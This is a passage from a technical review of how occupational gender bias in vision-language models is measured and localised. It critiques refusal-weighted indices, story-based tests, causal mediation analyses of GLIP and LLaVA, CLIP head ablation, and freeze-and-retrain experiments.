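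Their choice index makes this conclusion hard to assess because it counts a refusal as 0.5. Suppose a model always favours the same group when it answers. If it refuses 90% of the time, its index is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, a severity of 0.05. If it refuses 60% of the time, the index is 0.70 and the severity 0.20. The measured bias quadruples although the preference is the same. The comparison reports severities but not refusal rates, so the increase for race could come from fewer refusals, a stronger preference or both.

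The association index uses the confidence the model reports, from 0 to 100, instead of token probabilities, and models may report confidence differently for words and pictures. The pictures also show more than the attribute. For example, the image generator's prompts conveyed income through clothing and background. The study offers only indirect evidence about occupational gender bias because it tested one model on decisions about students, and the increase for gender did not produce a significant image result.

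### A story for the person in the photograph

Researchers can reduce refusals by giving the model a task that does not ask about the person pictured. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* presented a photograph as the user's own and asked for a short story about an imaginary character, including the character's job. No model refused in a manually checked sample. By contrast, GPT-5 declined or expressed uncertainty on 49% to 97% of the prompts sampled from four existing picture benchmarks.

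The score measures how unevenly each story detail is divided between female and male users. If F and M are the numbers of stories for women and men in which a particular job appears:

score = 100 × |F − M| / (F + M)

If 30 stories for women and 10 for men feature a nurse, the score for "nurse" is 50. The researchers average the scores for all jobs, do the same for field of study, personality, education and family situation, and then average the five results.

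The two Qwen scores mentioned earlier, 21.43 and 27.32, come from this task and correspond to an average division of about 61 to 39 and 64 to 36. The text-only model received a sentence such as "Hi! I'm a woman." in place of the photograph. The researchers suggest that a photograph may trigger existing associations more effectively because it gives the cue less explicitly, or that training on images may have strengthened the associations. Their comparison cannot separate these explanations, because one combination is missing:

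| Cue | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence stating gender | 21.43 | Not reported |
| Photograph | Not possible | 27.32 |

Testing Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the sentence without a photograph would supply the missing comparison. A score near 21 would suggest that the photograph caused the increase, while a score near 27 would suggest that the increase came from a difference between the models.

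Chance also affects the score. If a job appears in ten stories and has no connection with the user's gender, its expected score is 24.6 rather than zero, because ten stories rarely split exactly five to five. A model that writes about many rare jobs can therefore seem more biased than one that repeats a few common ones, so the 5.9-point difference could partly reflect more varied stories. The difference also combines five kinds of story detail. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.31 for jobs alone, but there is no published job score for the text-only model.

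Xu and Wang also used stories, but they gave the same models the same text with and without a picture. The gap in social status between the male and female characters was larger without the picture in four of the six models, and the gap in who became the main character was larger without it in two. Pictures did not consistently increase bias on this indirect task. However, the text identified the characters' genders in both conditions, and the researchers had removed pictures with obvious stereotypical cues. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding a picture to a written gender cue, not of replacing that cue with a picture.

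### Added bias or an exposed prior

Pictures could increase measured bias in two ways. They could add bias, if the vision encoder or image training supplied associations that the model lacks when given only words. They could also expose a text prior that post-training had hidden, because a picture is less likely than the written question to trigger a neutral answer. In that case, the whole stereotype could come from the language backbone, even though the bias is much easier to detect with pictures.

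Three measurements would help to separate these explanations, and they work best when the researcher keeps the wording of the question and the answer options the same:

| Measurement | If pictures add bias | If pictures expose a text prior |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds between the two people, leaving out "unknown" | Stronger stereotype with the picture | Similar in both conditions |
| The same test before training in neutral answers | Bias is already higher with the picture | Little difference between conditions |
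| An indirect task, with the same model and both forms of cue | Bias is higher with the picture | Little difference between conditions |

Calculating the log-odds may not require a new experiment. Rezaei and colleagues already compute the probabilities of A, B and C to determine each answer, so they could compare the probabilities of the two people, even on questions where the model answered "unknown". This would also avoid the selection problem in comparing only answers that name a person. If the log-odds stayed the same while the probability of "unknown" fell, the picture would have made the association more visible in the model's answers without strengthening it.

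However, post-training may change the ratio between the two people's probabilities as well as the probability of "unknown", and very small probabilities can be unstable. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" after short sentences, but only in base models, because instruction-tuned models gave both words negligible probability at that point. In the four base models, a sentence about someone shopping in a stereotypically gendered place, such as a cosmetics store, multiplied the odds of the stereotypical pronoun by about 2.2 on average across the concepts tested. When the person only walked past, the factor was about 1.9. An object in the background of a picture might trigger a text association in the same way, even if it has nothing to do with the person.

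Testing a VLM before it learns to answer neutrally would avoid the small probabilities, but such a model may not follow a multiple-choice question. Researchers could give it an unfinished sentence and compare the probabilities of the next words, using the same sentence at each stage of training. The VLM would need to be built on a base language model, since an instruction-tuned model may already have learned to answer neutrally.

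Indirect tasks work with finished models, including commercial ones, but they may measure a different kind of bias. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI, reports that GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of direct questions about whom to favour but only 1.6% of sentence completions. Among the prompts it answered, the stereotypical share fell from 100% on direct questions to 57.4% on completions. This contradicts the summary's claim that models counter stereotypes on direct questions and reproduce them on indirect ones. An indirect task can therefore reduce refusals and still produce less stereotyped answers, so researchers should compare words and pictures within the same task.

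## Interventions inside the model: vision layers and language layers

Comparing a model's answers with and without a picture shows whether the picture affects them, but not how it does so inside the model. To study that, researchers change the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction from image tokens and found that the model guessed "female" for fewer nurses. Other studies compare a model's vision and language sides, with conflicting results about which contributes more.

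### Total, direct and indirect effects

Several of these studies use causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a chosen part of the model, called the mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to gender bias in text-only language models. They found that a small part of the network carried most of the effect and some components strengthened the bias while others weakened it.

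The method uses three runs of the model. In an invented example, the model first receives a photograph of a male nurse and the question "Is there a male nurse in the photo?", and its log-odds of "yes" are +1.0. In the second run, the researcher changes "male" to "female" in the question, and the log-odds fall to 0. In the third run, the question still contains "female", but the researcher replaces one layer's activations with those from the first run, and the log-odds rise to +0.6.

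total effect = changed question − original question = 0 − 1.0 = −1.0

indirect effect = changed question − changed question with the layer restored = 0 − 0.6 = −0.6

direct effect = total effect − indirect effect = −0.4

The layer's share is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, or 60%.

If restoring the layer had instead raised the log-odds to +1.2, the indirect effect would have been −1.2, the direct effect +0.2 and the share 120%. A share above 100% means the other routes through the model push the answer in the opposite direction. *manymome*, a paper on a statistics package, explains that such a share has no clear interpretation, and the package calculates a share only when all the effects have the same sign. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* adds that a share can look large even when the effects are too small to matter.

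The shares of different layers do not have to add up to 100%, because a signal passes through one layer after another and every layer on its route could have a share of 100%.

### Masking people in GLIP

*Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied causal mediation analysis to GLIP, a vision-language model that finds objects in pictures. GLIP receives a picture and a list of object names, such as "teddy bear", "handbag" and "fork". An image encoder and a text encoder process these inputs separately, and a third module combines the results.

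Weng and colleagues measured how often GLIP reported each object when it was not there, and compared the rates for pictures of men and pictures of women. For 66 objects in the COCO dataset, the absolute differences added up to 1.434, or about 2.2 percentage points per object. In the smaller PASCAL-Sentence dataset, GLIP wrongly reported most pets and pieces of furniture more often in pictures of women, and most vehicles more often in pictures of men.

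The researchers then removed gender from one input at a time. They either masked the people in the picture or replaced "man" and "woman" in the text with "person".

| Dataset | Unchanged | People masked | Gender words neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 1.434 | 0.967 (−32.57%) | 1.212 (−15.48%) |
| PASCAL-Sentence | 0.763 | 0.664 (−12.98%) | 0.720 (−5.64%) |

Changing only the image encoder's activations produced about 53% of the effect of masking people in the input. Weng and colleagues conclude that image features contribute the most to the bias. They also tried a remedy for each encoder. Blending each picture's features with those of a face of the opposite gender lowered the COCO score by 22.04%, while blending gender words with their opposites in the text encoder lowered it by 7.81%.

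This comparison favours the image side, because a list of objects contains very little gender information to remove. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the simple text probably affected the result. Masking a person also removes much more than gender, including clothing, posture and anything the person is holding. If masking made GLIP report a third fewer absent objects for men and women alike, the score would fall by a third even though GLIP's gender associations had not changed.

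Two thirds of the COCO score remained after the researchers removed the people from the pictures. Part of that remainder is chance, because when the researchers randomly split pictures of one gender into two halves, the halves differed by 0.278 for men and 0.359 for women. Much of the rest probably comes from the scenes, since Hirota and colleagues found that photographs of women and men have different backgrounds. The score is also based on mistakes about objects rather than associations with occupations, so these percentages do not measure how much occupational bias comes from images.

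### Changing one word in the question

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* found the largest effects on the language side instead. The researchers tested six main VLMs: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT (LLaVA-1.6) and InstructBLIP, each at about 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They also tested MiniCPM-V 2.6 and InternVL3.5. Using photographs from FACET and COCO, they asked, "Is there a {gender} {occupation} in the photo?", first with the gender of the person shown and then with the opposite gender.

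The intervention replaced the activations for the opposite-gender question, one layer at a time, with a mixture of 40% from the original question and 60% from the changed one. The table gives each layer's share of the total effect on the FACET photographs.

| Model | First language layer | Middle language layer | Last language layer | Vision layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33% | 59% | 65% | 34–35% |
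| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82% | 107% | 111% | 78–79% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 11% | 39% | 50% | 0% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 5% | 25% | 37% | 0% |

The last language layer of LLaVA-1.5-13B had an indirect effect of −0.165 and a total effect of −0.148. The direct effect was therefore +0.017, and the indirect effect's share of the total exceeded 100%, as in the invented example.

A model with perfect gender recognition and no stereotypes would still have a large total effect in this experiment, because the photograph shows a person of the first gender and the model should answer "yes" less often when the question names the other one. An occupational bias would instead appear as a difference between jobs, for example if the wrong gender word changed the answer less for "female nurse" than for "female electrician". The layer shares combine all the jobs, so they mainly reflect how a model checks a gender word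 against a picture.

The prominence of the language layers also follows largely from the design. The two questions differ by one word, which enters the model as text. If the researchers had replaced a language layer's entire output, all later layers would have received the same input as for the original question, so the model would have given its original answer and the layer's share would have been 100%. This would be true of every language layer, wherever the model had learned its associations. The smaller shares in the table partly reflect the 40% mixture.

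The vision-layer shares in LLaVA-1.5 are harder to explain. Its vision encoder receives only the picture, so its activations should be the same for both questions, and swapping them should change nothing. Swapping them in InstructBLIP's vision layers did change nothing. But in LLaVA-1.5-7B, every vision layer had nearly the same share as the first language layer, which suggests a constant offset in the measurement.

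The study's checks on LLaVA-1.5-7B support this explanation. One check gave shares of 0% for the first language layer and 58% to 96% for the last, depending on how the researchers summarised the activations. Another, which measured the effects in log-odds, implies shares of about 282% for the vision layers and 290% to 337% for the language layers. The 65% and 35% figures therefore do not reliably divide the effect between language and vision.

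### InstructBLIP without the occupation

The detailed results for InstructBLIP-7B only partly support the study's claim that the vision layers have the largest effects when the question leaves out the occupation.

| What the question mentions | Total effect | Language layers | Vision layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, occupation | −0.311 | −0.095 to −0.274 | −0.026 to −0.032 |
| Gender, occupation, skin tone | −0.311 | −0.179 to −0.195 | −0.158 to −0.163 |
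| Gender, skin tone | −0.105 | −0.147 to −0.153 | −0.158 |
| Gender, hair colour | −0.121 | −0.079 to −0.105 | −0.058 |
| Gender, hair type | −0.279 | −0.195 to −0.216 | −0.179 |
| Skin tone, hair colour, hair type | −0.042 | −0.258 to −0.263 | −0.268 to −0.274 |

The vision layers had slightly larger effects in two of the four questions without an occupation and smaller effects in the other two. Their largest increase came from a question that added skin tone and kept the occupation, so leaving out the occupation cannot be the only cause. In the last row, the indirect effects are more than six times the total effect, which makes any share meaningless. These results show that the pattern depends on the wording of the question, but they are weak evidence that InstructBLIP relies on a visual bias when the question omits the occupation.

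### Why the GLIP and question-word studies disagree

Weng and colleagues changed both the picture and the text, whereas *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* changed only a word. Changing only a word can trace how that word affects the answer, but not how much the person's appearance contributes. The GLIP experiment removes visual evidence, but it compares masking a whole person with changing a few words in a list of objects. The studies also measure different outcomes in different kinds of model, so both sets of results could be correct.

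A fairer comparison would make the two changes equally informative. Xiao and colleagues came close with GenderBias-VL, where changing gender in the picture produced only somewhat more bias on average than changing it in the question. Researchers could repeat both changes while replacing activations at each layer, and calculate the effects separately for each job. Even then, the results would show how gender information moves through the model, but not where the association between jobs and gender came from.

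### Layer effects and later changes in bias

The question-word study also tested whether bias is best reduced in the layers with the largest indirect effects. The researchers multiplied some of the weights in six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and measured the change in a bias score that started at 0.326. They counted an increase in the score as an improvement.

| Layer | Indirect effect | Weights × 0.5 | Weights × 0.7 | Weights × 0.9 |
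|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | −0.0384 | +0.049 | +0.043 | +0.052 |
| Middle language | −0.0685 | +0.010 | +0.003 | +0.001 |
| Last language | −0.0755 | +0.153 | +0.182 | +0.189 |
| First vision | −0.0390 | +0.176 | +0.183 | +0.194 |
| Middle vision | −0.0404 | +0.158 | +0.160 | +0.161 |
| Last vision | −0.0400 | +0.161 | +0.161 | +0.161 |

The middle language layer had the second-largest indirect effect, but intervening there hardly changed the score. Intervening in the vision layers changed it substantially despite their small indirect effects. The researchers report a correlation of 0.33 at the middle intervention strength and caution against using indirect effects to choose where to intervene. With only six layers, the 95% interval around that correlation runs from about −0.66 to +0.90. The published values instead give a correlation of −0.18 between the size of the indirect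 effect and the change in the score, which also supports the caution.

The apparent success of the interventions in the vision layers is doubtful, however. A real effect should shrink as the weights approach their original values, but only the middle language layer followed this pattern. In four of the other layers, the mildest intervention produced the largest change, and in the last vision layer all three changes were equal. Much of the increase may therefore come from a difference between the baseline run and the later runs.

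The meaning of an increase is also unclear. By the published formula, the score is the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, so an increase would mean more errors. The researchers warn that the changes in the vision layers may reflect lost visual ability, because a model that can no longer interpret the picture may answer "no".

### Four attention heads in CLIP

Yasser and colleagues intervened only in CLIP's vision encoder and measured the effect on the model's choice of occupation. Their version of CLIP has 384 attention heads, each of which adds to the final vector for a picture. For each profession, the researchers averaged each head's output over the photographs and measured the average's similarity to phrases for the job and for gender. They used these similarities to select four heads, then replaced each head's output with its average over all images,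 which removes what the head contributes about a particular picture.

Across the professions with significant gender differences, the association between gender and the chosen label fell from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing four random heads from the same layers left the average at 0.381. The effect was much larger for doctors:

| True doctors | Labelled "doctor", before | After | Labelled "nurse", before | After |
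|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 13.4% | 29.6% | 78.2% | 55.3% |
| Men | 37.2% | 38.3% | 39.4% | 36.7% |

The intervention reduced the ratio of women's to men's odds of "nurse" over "doctor" from 5.5 to about 1.9, but it also lowered accuracy for real nurses by 5.4 percentage points. In a similar attempt for age, removing three heads lowered the association only from 0.224 to 0.222.

The random control shows that the result is not a general effect of removing heads. However, the researchers tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds, kept the one that reduced the bias most without lowering accuracy, and used the same photographs for the final test. They did no such search for the random heads, so the measured difference between the selected and random heads may be somewhat too large.

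The large change for doctors is good evidence that gender information from the vision encoder causes part of the error. It does not establish that the encoder contains the link between women and nursing. The part of the similarity between a picture and a label that comes from gender is approximately:

gender contribution = (gender part of the picture vector) × (gender part of the label vector)

Suppose the picture of a female doctor has a gender component of 0.3 and the label "nurse" has one of 0.2, where positive values mean "female". Gender then adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the similarity, and setting either number to zero removes this contribution. The head with the largest effect matched phrases such as "A photo of a woman", so it may only encode the person's gender. The association with the job could come from the text encoder's vector for "nurse".

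### Training one half and freezing the other

*Freeze and Reveal* (Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify whether the text side or the vision side of a model is more biased. It retrained one side at a time in CLIP and PaliGemma2, a generative VLM, while keeping the other side frozen, and compared how much each choice reduced bias.

The training data were captioned celebrity photographs that went against stereotypes about smiling, beards, fringes, glasses and age. In the VisoGender test, a model has to match the right gender to people in occupational scenes of one or two people. Kavuri and colleagues defined the gender gap as the difference between the model's accuracy for men and its accuracy for women.

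| Model and part trained | One person: accuracy | One person: gap | Two people: accuracy | Two people: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, untrained | 94% | 6 points | 56% | 30 points |
| CLIP, text side | 94% | 5 | 57% | 17 |
| CLIP, vision side | 97% | 0 | 58% | 8 |
| CLIP, both | 97% | 0 | 63% | 7 |
| PaliGemma2, untrained | 63% | 33 | 68% | 45 |
| PaliGemma2, text side | 99% | 1 | 75% | 7 |
| PaliGemma2, vision side | 40% | 3 | 56% | 18 |
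| PaliGemma2, both | 97% | 1 | 81% | 10 |

They conclude that the more biased part is the vision encoder in CLIP and the text side in PaliGemma2. But the gap is a poor measure of occupational bias because it mostly measures a model's general default toward one gender. A model that linked nurses with women and mechanics with men equally strongly could have no overall gap, because its errors about male nurses and female mechanics would balance. A model that always answered "female" would have the largest possible gap, even if it ignored the job.

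A gap can also be small because the model is very good or very bad at the task. At 99% average accuracy, the gap cannot exceed 2 points, so training PaliGemma2's text side may have taught the model to recognise gender without weakening any association with jobs. Training the vision side reduced the one-person gap almost as much, from 33 points to 3, but accuracy fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing between two options.

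Kavuri and colleagues suggest that the difference between the models could come from their sizes. PaliGemma2 has about 2.5 billion parameters on the text side and 0.5 billion on the vision side, so training the text side changes much more of the model. Intervening there could therefore be more effective even if the bias came from the vision encoder.

The other methods gave less consistent results. One method trained CLIP on stereotypical examples and then subtracted the resulting changes from its parameters. With two people in the picture, this left a gap of 8 points when applied to the text side and 33 points when applied to the vision side, the opposite of the pattern in the table. Accuracy was only 6% and 39%, respectively, so neither result is strong evidence about bias.

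### ViD and greater reliance on the picture

In *ViD*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) assume that language priors override what a picture shows, and try to strengthen the visual evidence. Without further training, they change the model's attention, which controls how information flows between tokens. Their preferred setting lets text tokens draw information from image tokens but suppresses the flow in the other direction. Although the method targets visual evidence, it changes attention in the layers of the language backbone.

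The experiments covered three VLMs, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Shikra. The score compares gender words in a model's answer with the gender label of the person shown, and values closer to 1 are better. Answers without a gender word are supposed to be left out. The table gives the scores and, in brackets, the percentage of answers that named a gender.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary model | With ViD |
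|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, FACET | 0.9274 (100%) | 0.9928 (95.4%) |
| LLaVA, COCO | 0.6708 (100%) | 0.9978 (91.2%) |
| InstructBLIP, FACET | 0.8896 (100%) | 0.9812 (100%) |
| Shikra, FACET | 0.9179 (5%) | 0.8899 (44.2%) |
| Shikra, COCO | 0.9379 (8%) | 0.9396 (73.2%) |

In a separate test on FACET, where lower scores mean less bias, ViD reduced the score for occupation from 0.1142 to 0.0974, a 14.7% reduction. The reduction was 11.9% when the test added skin tone and 10.3% when it added hair as well.

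A model may improve its main score by avoiding gender words. One rejected attention setting produced only nine gendered answers for 5,000 photographs but scored 0.9994. Nine answers cannot produce that average, so the calculation probably counts at least some of the other photographs as free of bias. Avoiding gender words cannot explain most of LLaVA's gain on COCO, where the score rose by 33 points and the share of gendered answers fell by only 9 points. The fall in Shikra's FACET score is hard to interpret because the ordinary model rarely named a gender.

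Zhao and colleagues do not test their assumption about the cause. By giving the model better access to the picture, ViD could correct errors that came from either a text prior or weak visual processing. Their closest measure of a text prior comes from a setting in which tokens can draw only on other text tokens. In that setting, LLaVA named men in 154 answers and women in 90, although the photographs were balanced. This suggests a general male default, but the answers cover fewer than 5% of the photographs and are not broken down by occupation.

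ViD also defines success in almost the opposite way from the GLIP study. Weng and colleagues made gender harder to detect so that it would have less influence on other answers, whereas Zhao and colleagues score a model higher for naming gender correctly. When Zhao and colleagues applied Weng and colleagues' method to LLaVA, the FACET score fell from 0.9274 to 0.7372, so the same intervention on vision can reduce bias by one measure and increase it by another.

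### Reducing a bias and finding its origin

Removing a bias by changing one component does not show that the bias arose there. Suppose a vision encoder's output indicates only that a picture contains a woman and a hospital ward, and the language backbone links women with nursing. Removing gender information from the encoder's output would remove the bias, and so would retraining the backbone. Both interventions could also work if the encoder itself had linked women with nursing, because the backbone could learn to ignore or reverse that link.

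Research on text-only models shows that a successful intervention can be misleading. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and the same kind of edit to random heads usually had much less effect. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. These optimized edits were often as effective at random heads as at the selected ones, and about as effective as training the whole model. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, five worked equally well.

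An earlier study of factual knowledge, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), compared the layers where a fact appeared to be stored with the layers where researchers could best change it. The fact's apparent location explained at most 3.2% of the variance in how well an edit worked, beyond what the choice of layer explained.

Wang and Veitch's result applies most directly to *Freeze and Reveal*, because training can teach either half of a model to compensate for the other. It applies less directly to Yasser and colleagues' work on the heads in CLIP, because they removed information without training a replacement. Their experiment shows that the model was using that information, which is stronger evidence than a successful retraining, but the link between gender and the job could still lie elsewhere.

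To find where the bias originates, researchers have to compare models whose components have learned different things. For example, they could test a language backbone before and after image training, or pair one vision encoder with several backbones. They could also train matching models on data in which only the captions, or only the pictures, link an occupation to a gender. If the association appeared only after training on one kind of data, that data would be a source of the bias, regardless of which layer was easiest to remove it from.
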